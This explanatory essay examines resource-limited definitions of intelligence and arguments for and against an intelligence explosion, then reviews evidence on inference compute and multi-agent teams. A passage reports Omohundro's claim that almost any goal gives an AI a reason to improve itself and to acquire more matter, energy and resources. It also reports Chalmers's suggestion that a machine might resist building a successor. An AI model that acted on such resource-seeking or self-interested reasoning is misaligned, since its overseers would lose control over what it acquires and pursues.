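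In their formula, however, "quickly" means in few turns, and the environment doesn't change between turns. Suppose a robot has to solve a scrambled Rubik's Cube and earns less the more moves it makes. If it twists the cube at random until the colours match, it loses nearly all its reward. If it instead simulates every sequence of moves in its memory before touching the cube, the search doesn't reduce its reward, even if it takes a century. Both methods are blind trial and error, but the formula penalises only moves made on the actual cube.

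The formula can account for slow thinking without mentioning resources if the environment moves on every second and treats a missing answer as a decision to do nothing. A slow thinker would then miss turns and usually earn less reward. On this reading, Legg and Hutter are right that limits are superfluous, because the behaviour of a real machine already reflects them. But the score then applies to a program running on a particular computer, as in Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. AIXI would do nothing for ever, because it would never finish choosing its first action.

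A time limit doesn't rule out a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. In the Turing test, judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a computer from a person. Block imagined a computer that passes by looking up every reply in a giant table prepared in advance. The table would be far too large for anyone to build, but Legg and Hutter agree that such a machine is possible in theory and that it challenges any measure based only on outward behaviour, including theirs. They answer, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". They are satisfied if a machine can solve a huge range of problems, even by using an absurdly large table.

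This answer is consistent with their formula. Over any fixed number of turns, someone with unlimited paper could write out AIXI's choices as a table, which would earn the same reward as AIXI. Most people would hesitate to call the table intelligent, and a resource-limited definition can explain why if it limits the right resources. Finding one entry in a well-organised table takes very little time, so a deadline would not exclude Block's machine, but a limit on memory would. Exhaustive search uses a tiny program but takes an enormous amount of time, so a definition has to limit both time and memory to exclude it as well as Block's machine.

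Another reason we hesitate to call the table intelligent may be that somebody had to work out all the replies, and we give that person the credit. If so, the example shows that it matters where a system's answers come from, which is closer to Chollet's concern with built-in knowledge than to a limit on computation.

### Systems that are never short of anything

Wang's definition risks leaving out systems that seem intelligent but rarely lack what they need. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describe two such kinds of system, though they agree with Wang that dealing well with scarcity is a key sign of intelligence. This explains why a nematode worm doesn't count as intelligent just because it survives, since its goals are simple and its environment is stable.

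A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge, and so many ways to solve each problem, that it hardly ever runs short of resources. Crosby and Shevlin give the example of bees, which navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days and a running record of their own speed and direction, so they have other methods if one fails. A "Fragile Genius" copes badly with scarcity but does something remarkable when others provide for it, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin add that most people are fragile geniuses, since few of us could find food or treat an injury without modern society.

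Wang has a partial answer to the first case. The definition counts only adaptation within a system's own lifetime, so whatever evolution built into the bee is instinct. It also allows a system to have all the knowledge and resources it needs for a few tasks, such as navigation. But Crosby and Shevlin imagine an expert that has enough of both in every field, and argue that it could still be intelligent. The composer is a harder case for Wang to answer. Wang could say that composing is a task without a known procedure, but the definition does not count the quality of the symphonies toward the composer's intelligence.

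Crosby and Shevlin would keep scarcity as the main theme but give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it does them. This moves partway towards Legg and Hutter's definition. It also fits ordinary judgement better, since an engineer doesn't become less intelligent by mastering a subject so well that its problems become routine.

### Why dividing by resources fails

The obvious way to include both success and resources in a definition is to divide success by resources, but this ratio can give an excellent score to something that does almost nothing. The rat example is another objection to it.

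Suppose a test has 100 questions with four possible answers each. A person gets 90 right in an hour, using 72,000 joules, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A tiny circuit that always picks the first answer gets 25 right and uses a millionth of a joule. The person gets 0.00125 right answers per joule and the circuit gets 25 million, so by this measure the circuit is 20 billion times as intelligent.

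Measuring the results in Yudkowsky's bits of optimization narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Random guessing would match the circuit slightly more than half the time, so the circuit's result counts as just under one bit, while the person's counts as about 140. The circuit still produces more than 400 million times as many bits per joule as the person.

We could subtract the marks that guessing would earn, which would reduce the circuit's score to zero. But a slightly larger circuit that could reliably answer one easy question would then take its place. A better remedy is to set a standard, such as 80 right answers, and ask how few resources a system needs to reach it. This excludes both circuits. However, the result depends on the standard, and a system that barely reaches it with few resources will rank above one that far exceeds it with slightly more.

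### A curve over budgets

Testers could report how well a system does at every budget instead of choosing one standard or one budget. The result is a curve of performance against resources. If one system's curve is above another's everywhere, it is better at any budget, but if the curves cross, which system is better depends on the budget. The curves for the steady program A and the fast program B from the earlier comparison cross at just under nine hours.

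Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly proposes testing versions of Wang's own AI system by comparing the answers each gives at different moments and with different amounts of memory. Wang expects this to rank some pairs of versions but not others, because the results may still depend on the tasks and the environment.

A curve of score against resources handles the awkward cases well. The circuit that always picks the first answer scores 25 marks with almost no resources and does no better with more. Block's table scores nothing until there is enough memory to store it. AIXI has no curve, because no finite amount of resources is enough to run it.

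A curve has two drawbacks. It needs another dimension for every additional resource, and to get a single score from it, someone has to decide how much each budget counts. If half of all jobs allow one hour and half allow ten, A averages 49.5 right answers and B averages 80. If nine jobs in ten allow ten hours, A averages 81.9 and moves ahead. The weights describe the jobs a system is likely to meet, and they can't be worked out from its design. Legg and Hutter make a comparable choice when they weight environments by simplicity.

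### AIXItl, or AIXI on a budget

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It first searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs of at most l bits that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn. On each turn, it runs these programs for up to t steps each. Every program proposes an action and estimates the reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. It can rely on the estimates because it has already excluded programs that might overestimate.

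This adds a guarantee that needs only finite resources. By Hutter's measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof of its reliability. But it may have to run about 2<sup>l</sup> programs on every turn. If l is 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word in a text file, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> programs. If each program took one second and they ran one after another, choosing a single action could take almost three trillion times the age of the universe. Useful programs are far longer than 100 bits, and each extra bit doubles the time.

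The limits t and l therefore apply to the programs that Hutter's AIXItl compares, while AIXItl itself needs vastly more. Bounded optimality is stricter, because it compares a program only with others that could run on the same machine. AIXItl also doesn't meet Wang's definition, since it gets its full allowance on every turn and never has to answer early. It does show that a finite system can approach AIXI as its limits rise, but the computation required makes the approach useless in practice.

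### What more hardware would change

The dispute affects how we describe a machine that gets more computing power. The o3 preview, for example, went from 75.7 to 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with about 172 times the compute. If gains like this held across a wide range of environments, the extra compute would have made the system more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition. If intelligence were instead defined as score divided by compute, it would have fallen to about 1/149 of its earlier value.

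By Omohundro's definition, which fixes the resource budget, the system is as intelligent as before, because it still scores 75.7 percent with the original amount of compute. For Wang, the higher score from extra compute is a gain in skill, and the system is more intelligent only if it now learns faster. A company that only doubled its data centres could therefore make its machines more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but not by Omohundro's, which would require a better program.

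## How does the definition support an argument for an intelligence explosion?

A resource-limited definition of intelligence can serve as the first premise of an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems with limited resources.
2. Designing AI is a problem of this kind.
3. Machines will come to solve it better than the people who made them.
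4. Each machine will design a successor that improves on it by enough for the gains to add up.
5. The necessary resources will not run out first.

If all five premises are true, machine intelligence will rise far beyond the human level. Omohundro is the main source for the first two, Muehlhauser and Salamon for much of the third, and Chalmers for the fourth. All of them mention resources, but none gives the fifth premise much support.

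### AI design as one problem among others

Omohundro listed proving theorems, writing programs and designing faster hardware as sample problems. His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) had already explained how to state the last two exactly. A programming problem specifies the task, how often each case will come up, and the hardware. The solution is a provably correct program with the shortest possible expected running time. A hardware problem specifies a permitted technology instead of a given machine, and the solver has to design both the machine and its software. The technology could be anything from a network of office PCs to structures built atom by atom.

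A system that can speed up programs can also work on its own code, which is another program. Under the definition, designing AI is the same kind of task as factoring a polynomial, only much harder. The definition also doesn't depend on what the solver is made of, so someone who doubts that a machine could be conscious can still accept every step of the argument. Chalmers gets the same advantage by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour for the purposes of his argument.

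*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) disputes the second premise. In Simon's terms, a well-structured problem, such as chess, has a definite test for a solution and a known set of possible moves. Building a general intelligence has neither, because nobody can measure how much closer a given change brings a system to the goal, and the work includes inventing the moves. Roitblat lists what people contribute to a language model, including its training data, its architecture and the measure of progress, and finds that the machine only adjusts the parameters.

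That list describes how people and machines divided the work in early 2025, and the division can change. Roitblat's claim that models cannot solve problems without a known answer is already out of date. The point about tests is harder to dismiss, because "design a more intelligent successor" becomes an exact problem only when somebody chooses a measure of intelligence, whereas "train this model to the same standard with half the compute" already is one. The second premise is therefore more likely to hold for gains in efficiency than for gains in capability.

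### Machines that outdo their makers

One reason to expect machines to become better programmers than people is that people are rather bad at programming. Omohundro cites an industry formula under which a million-line program takes about 5,600 person-months, or about nine lines per programmer per day. In one of his own projects, fifteen researchers and graduate students examined about 30 lines of code over six months before anyone noticed a timing error.

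Muehlhauser and Salamon note that nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 75 metres per second and that the skull limits the brain's size, whereas a machine could use much faster connections and fill a warehouse. People could also copy a successful program in moments or edit it directly. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that once a machine designs AI better than people do, it can use that skill to become even better at designing AI.

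Chalmers splits the third premise into two steps. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, probably within centuries. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it faster, and failing that, they could simulate a brain in detail. The second step is that AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades, provided that the first AI comes from an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not extendible either, because making a simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

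A machine that could design a better one might still not do so. Omohundro (2007) argues in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* that almost any goal gives a rational system a reason to improve itself, because a more efficient system achieves more with the same resources. For example, a chess program that pursued victory rationally would have a reason to study compiler design. Chalmers is less sure. He calls anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems a "defeater", and thinks motives are the most likely kind. People might ban the work or build machines that aren't inclined to do it, and a machine might conclude that a successor would be against its interests.

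The definition gives limited support to the argument for an intelligence explosion. If human intelligence is what one kind of brain achieves with about 20 watts and a few decades of learning, it would be a strange coincidence if nothing could do better. This suggests that better designers than humans are possible, but not that anyone will build them.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Chalmers describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. To argue that AI could reach this level, he relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

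The thesis quantifies each step of Good's argument. If the best machine people can build is 50 percent more intelligent than they are, that machine can build a successor 50 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

The table compares this with a series in which each gain is half the size of the last. Both start from an ability of 1.

| Round | Every gain is 50% | Gains of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on |
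|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 57.67 | 2.38 |
| Without end | no limit | 2.38 |

If each round of self-improvement raises ability by 50%, ten rounds multiply it about 58 times. If the first gain is 50% but each later gain is half the one before, ability never passes about 2.4 times its starting level, and nearly all the progress comes in the first four or five rounds. Because the first gain is the same in both cases, an observer who saw only that round could not tell which case it was.

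Ability can also grow without limit even if the gains shrink. If each round's gain is 50 percent divided by the round number (50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 percent and so on), ability will eventually pass any level, but it reaches only 3.7 times its starting level after ten rounds and takes about 2,600 rounds to reach 58 times. Few people would call that an explosion unless each round were extremely short.

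Chalmers recognises that the gains in intelligence might shrink from one generation of AI to the next. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that if they shrank fast enough, intelligence would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument already requires every gain to be at least a fixed size, so McDermott had not found a mistake in the logic. McDermott could still deny that the gains will stay that large. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on the original article focused on the proportionality thesis, since the whole argument may depend on it.

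Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only until the gains produce superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times human ability, 12 rounds of 50 percent improvement are enough, or 49 rounds of 10 percent.

He expects a 10 percent increase in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger still, but his evidence for this is thin. He points to Alan Turing, one of the inventors of the computer. He suggests that Turing had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed "nothing of importance".

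A resource-limited definition doesn't determine how much better the next machine will be, and often it doesn't even give "50 percent better" a meaning. It can rank systems that have the same fixed budget, but someone still has to choose the units for measuring the difference between them. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. On a scale that adds one point each time the original score doubles, ten successive 50 percent increases in that score add less than six points. He therefore limits the argument to scales that agree reasonably well with our intuitions about intelligence.

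He also offers a version that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which increases once the first has increased enough. This version avoids disputes over definitions, but it still requires proportionate gains in the first ability. It is also unclear whether much better programmers would be much better at anything else.

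A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how weak the argument for an intelligence explosion is without the premise that each improvement produces a proportionate improvement in the next generation. Suppose we could teach someone to be a "superteacher", who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and this would lead to a "teaching explosion". Teaching well in limited time is also a problem of the kind that Omohundro defines. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the capacity of the brain would eventually limit the gains. A defender of Good's argument has to show that AI design differs from teaching in these respects.

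### Will the resources last?

The definition makes resources part of intelligence but leaves open how much a machine can get. It also implies that a fixed supply would eventually limit improvement. *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, conjectures that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best possible mind for their computing resources. If so, a machine that rewrites its own software on the same computer will make smaller and smaller gains as it approaches that optimum. The slides then describe "expanding minds", which can also acquire more resources.

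Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek more matter, energy and space, but this doesn't show that the system would get them. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature die out for lack of energy or something similar. He thinks foreseeable energy supplies will probably last for many generations of superhuman AI, but gives no calculation.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving software, improving chip design, and producing more chips. Better software can run on existing machines. The other two routes add computing power, but depend on factories and equipment that take time to build.

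### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the most detailed attack on the last two premises in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

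Even exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, or 20 years if the quantity doubles every two years. Growth that starts fast also often slows down. In 1960 a well-known model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion. One is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, so its defenders have to do more than show that explosive growth is possible. The other four concern the growth itself.

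**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

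The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Maintaining the pace of doubling therefore took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 7 percent a year.

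**A single bottleneck can limit overall progress.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Resources and physics impose limits. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, dense circuits overheat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars.

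**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

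This last argument is weaker than the one about ideas, because it depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites critics to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published a year later, is one. But budgets have grown rapidly along with it, so its growth doesn't show that each gain in ability produces the next.

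Thorstad also objects that Chalmers's remark about Turing is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will stay proportionate over many rounds. The remark also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent, but they did not design computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the example, since Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and Turing's own lead over the average person in design ability was arguably enormous.

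Thorstad's other target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) contains this formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Here "optimization power" means the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, which differs from Yudkowsky's use of the term. "Recalcitrance" is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If the AI supplies the effort in proportion to its intelligence (I) and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as 1/I. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to I², which is singular growth, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

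To argue that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposes that the capacity of AI systems doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, broadly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, as the eighteen-fold figure shows, and that intelligence didn't double each time hardware capacity did. On this evidence, recalcitrance has been rising.

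Thorstad is also unconvinced by Bostrom's remaining reasons. Bostrom suggests that engineers could simplify the first simulated brain, train systems on something like the whole Library of Congress, or buy more hardware. Thorstad thinks these could plausibly improve AI but sees no reason to expect an explosion from them. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that AI might reach a level of general reasoning at which it rapidly improves itself. Thorstad regards both suggestions as restatements of the hope they are meant to support.

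Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an explosion. Thorstad thinks a thousandfold increase in twenty years is often too slow to qualify. Chalmers requires only superintelligence within decades of the first superhuman machine, so steady exponential growth at that pace would meet his definition.

### When better AI means more researchers

Thorstad anticipates the reply that AIs would be better researchers than humans. They might be, but the easy discoveries will still be made first, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks clever machines would never face diminishing returns, but a weaker one to someone who accepts diminishing returns and expects the number of researchers to grow faster than the difficulty of making discoveries.

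If AI does the research, a program that needs half the compute lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Better chips did not add chip researchers in this way, because those researchers were people. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, and the first takes a year. With a constant staff, the next two doublings take 18 months and then 27. If the staff doubles each time efficiency does, they take 9 months and then a little under 7. But if each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 15 months and then almost 19, even with the staff doubling. In this example, progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

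Ord shows the same thing with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = k × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

- A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant for its productivity.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1. It is lower if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.
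- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

If L is constant and β is positive, growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect. But if AI does all the research, L equals the available compute C multiplied by A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = k × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>. With C constant, growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, so diminishing returns slow growth but don't necessarily prevent an explosion.

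Seen this way, the Moore's law figures are less discouraging than they look. Chip density doubled about 21.5 times in forty-three years while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the last, far less than twice as much. If each doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up. Thorstad is right that even mild diminishing returns become severe over many rounds, but a workforce that doubles every round compounds much faster.

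This calculation doesn't show that AI will improve explosively, because chip density and AI software are different problems. The relevant figure is the one for AI research, which others have tried to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats diminishing returns as the obstacle an explosion has to overcome, and it requires self-sustaining acceleration rather than a temporary rise in the growth rate. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, argues that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, partly because each new version may take more resources to check.

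More researchers may also need more equipment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that sceptics believe ideas eventually have to be tested in large experiments. If so, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computers might mostly lengthen the wait to run those experiments. This is Thorstad's bottleneck argument again, and the equation above leaves it out because it includes compute only as a means of running researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* nevertheless considers it plausible that software progress alone could keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

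Even if it did, this would be growth in efficiency. Ord points out that AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, which might speed up progress further. Chalmers thinks that speed and numbers alone could come close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years.

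## Is a faster or cheaper system a more intelligent one?

If engineers made an AI a thousand times more efficient without changing any of its answers, its owner could run a thousand copies on the same computers, or get each answer much sooner. By Legg and Hutter's definition, the AI would be as intelligent as before, because their formula leaves out thinking time. By Omohundro's, it would be more intelligent if it could now finish problems on which it used to run out of time. Many growth models of AI research track efficiency, so they predict an intelligence explosion only if extra speed and copies lead to much greater ability.

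### Speeding up the agent, its world or both

Hutter imagines an agent dealing with an environment and changes the speed of each.

If a mind and its surroundings both run ten times faster, they act on each other exactly as before. The inhabitants of a simulated world could not tell that someone had sped it up, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. If they could look out at the real world, its people would appear slower "but not dumber". People in the real world would see the simulated society advance faster than their own, until they could no longer follow it.

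Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. More happens between decisions, so the agent has more information but less time to think about each piece. Hutter compares this to working with colleagues who take too long to reply. If they answered faster, you would get more done, until you could no longer take in all their answers.

If an agent speeds up but its environment doesn't, it has more time to think about each thing it observes, but it learns fewer new facts per hour of its own time. A chess player who thought ten times as fast under the same clock would probably play better, because the board shows everything that matters, whereas a doctor with the same speedup would still have to wait for the blood test. To the people around it, the faster agent makes more intelligent decisions, though Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited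 information.

Extra computing power can also run more agents instead of faster ones. This doesn't make any individual more intelligent. The group might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

Speed and intelligence are therefore different. People are more intelligent than dogs, for example, but not faster. Yet many programs make better decisions when they can compute more, so a faster machine can change a program's decisions as well as speed them up. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw "a clear boundary between speed and intelligence". Deadlines make this even harder, since two programs that reach the same decision given a day may reach different ones given a minute.

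### An explosion of labour

These growth models treat a more efficient AI as a larger number of researchers, so Ord calls the runaway growth they describe an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion".

Ord still regards such a model as a rough lower bound on what might happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Having that option should not slow progress if they choose well, and the fastest route presumably combines both kinds of improvement.

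However, this is a lower bound on the growth of research labour, not on how intelligent the later systems will be. Ord says that an actual intelligence explosion still needs its own model, and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* at least treats the two quantities separately.

### The same thinking with better equipment

Some sceptics would say there is nothing further to model, because the advantages people usually list for a superintelligent machine are speed, memory, easy copying and freedom from fatigue. An accountant with a spreadsheet gets through more work than one with a pencil, but both do the same sums. On this view, "superintelligence" is ordinary thinking with better equipment, and a person with enough time could follow anything the machine worked out.

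At a million times human speed, a forty-year career takes 21 minutes, and a problem that needs ten thousand years of human thought takes less than four days. No person lives long enough to solve that problem alone, even if every step is of a familiar kind. A definition of intelligence with fixed resource limits counts this as a difference in intelligence. A sceptic may not call it that, but the machine can still solve the problem.

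A faster system cannot solve every problem, though. Vinge asked in the 1993 essay whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. If a way of thinking cannot produce an idea, running it faster only makes it fail sooner. Researchers can measure how much extra computation helps today's AI by giving the same model different amounts of it.

### Longer attempts

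The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use other tools. It measured their budgets in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports large gains from larger token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering by about 25 percent. In AISI's hacking exercises, the agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of hacking task that the leading models complete 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than the usual time horizon. That length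 rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

These gains take more and more tokens. In its hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds three points, a gain of thirty points takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many tokens.

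Some tasks hardly benefit from extra compute. On HealthBench, a test that scores answers to medical questions against criteria written by physicians, every model's score stopped rising within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of feedback. After each submission, the model received either a message saying whether its answer was right or only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The chance to submit again helped on every benchmark in this comparison. Feedback on correctness mattered most on a test of expert knowledge and a test of software repair.

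Newer models usually reached higher scores with large token budgets, partly because they could solve harder tasks. An extra million tokens therefore helps a better model more. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and draws the stronger conclusion that more computation cannot enable a model to solve a problem beyond its abilities. But each model made only one attempt per question, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a model could do with many attempts.

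*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that additional reasoning brings smaller and smaller gains, and that models sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one when they reason for longer.

### Many attempts

A user can ask a model the same question many times instead of letting it think for longer. The chance that at least one answer is right rises with the number of attempts, but the user still has to pick the right one.

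For example, a model might give the correct answer to a question 10 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, with its other answers scattered. After 50 attempts, the chance that the correct answer has appeared at least once is 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 99.5 percent. But a user who takes the most common answer will almost always get the wrong one, and more attempts make this more likely. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) finds that the most common answer settles within a few dozen attempts.

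A program trained to select among attempts doesn't necessarily pick a correct one, even when one exists. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the number of attempts on a set of hard problems was increased from 8 to 16. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 60.3 to 68.9 percent, but the share on which the program selected a correct answer stayed at about 38 percent.

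Bay and Yearick note that a few fields have a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. A proof checker can check a proof, and a test suite can check a program, although a faulty program may pass if the tests are incomplete. In these fields, a system can solve a problem even if only one of its thousands of attempts succeeds.

Even with a reliable checker, the gains from adding agents level off. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Fifty agents working separately achieved 81 to 100 percent of the improvement that a hundred did.

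If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is μ + σ × a<sub>N</sub>. The factor a<sub>N</sub> grows very slowly:

| Number of attempts (N) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best over the average (a<sub>N</sub>) | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The first ten attempts gain 1.5 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 gains only about 0.6. Matching a system whose average score is five standard deviations higher would take about 2 million attempts. These figures are only a rough guide because real scores often don't follow a bell curve, especially when many attempts fail completely or reach the maximum score.

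### Teams of agents

Agents can also share what they find. In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues compared a hundred agents working separately with ten teams of ten that shared notes on a forum. The teams did better on ten of the twelve tasks. On one that involved putting a difficult mathematical proof into a form a computer could check, the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. Working longer helped far less. When the researchers tested this on one task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7.

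Bigger teams did not always do better. A single team of 100 did worse than both a team of 64 and ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tested it.

The agents in these experiments ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Wang and colleagues also compared teams of these agents with separate agents running on a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, at the same cost. The small model's teams won on four of eight tasks. This is good evidence that teams of weaker agents can replace stronger ones on some problems, but all eight tasks had an automatic scorer.

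Without one, teams of identical agents can add surprisingly little. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had up to thirty copies of a small model debate their answers. They estimated how many independent opinions such a group is worth:

N<sub>eff</sub> = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ (rho) measures how strongly their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more agents can't raise that above two. On a hard multiple-choice test, thirty debating agents produced no more variety of answers than one. Only mixing models from different developers raised the limit. Most of the benefit credited to debate seemed to come from looking at the question again, because agents improved about as much when they read irrelevant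 text instead of one another's answers.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent also depends on how well the work divides. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents and teams in 260 set-ups with equal compute. They report that teams did up to 80.8 percent better on financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts. On planning tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Mistakes also spread much more when there was no central check on the agents' work. The researchers' statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in results, so these are only tendencies.

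### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

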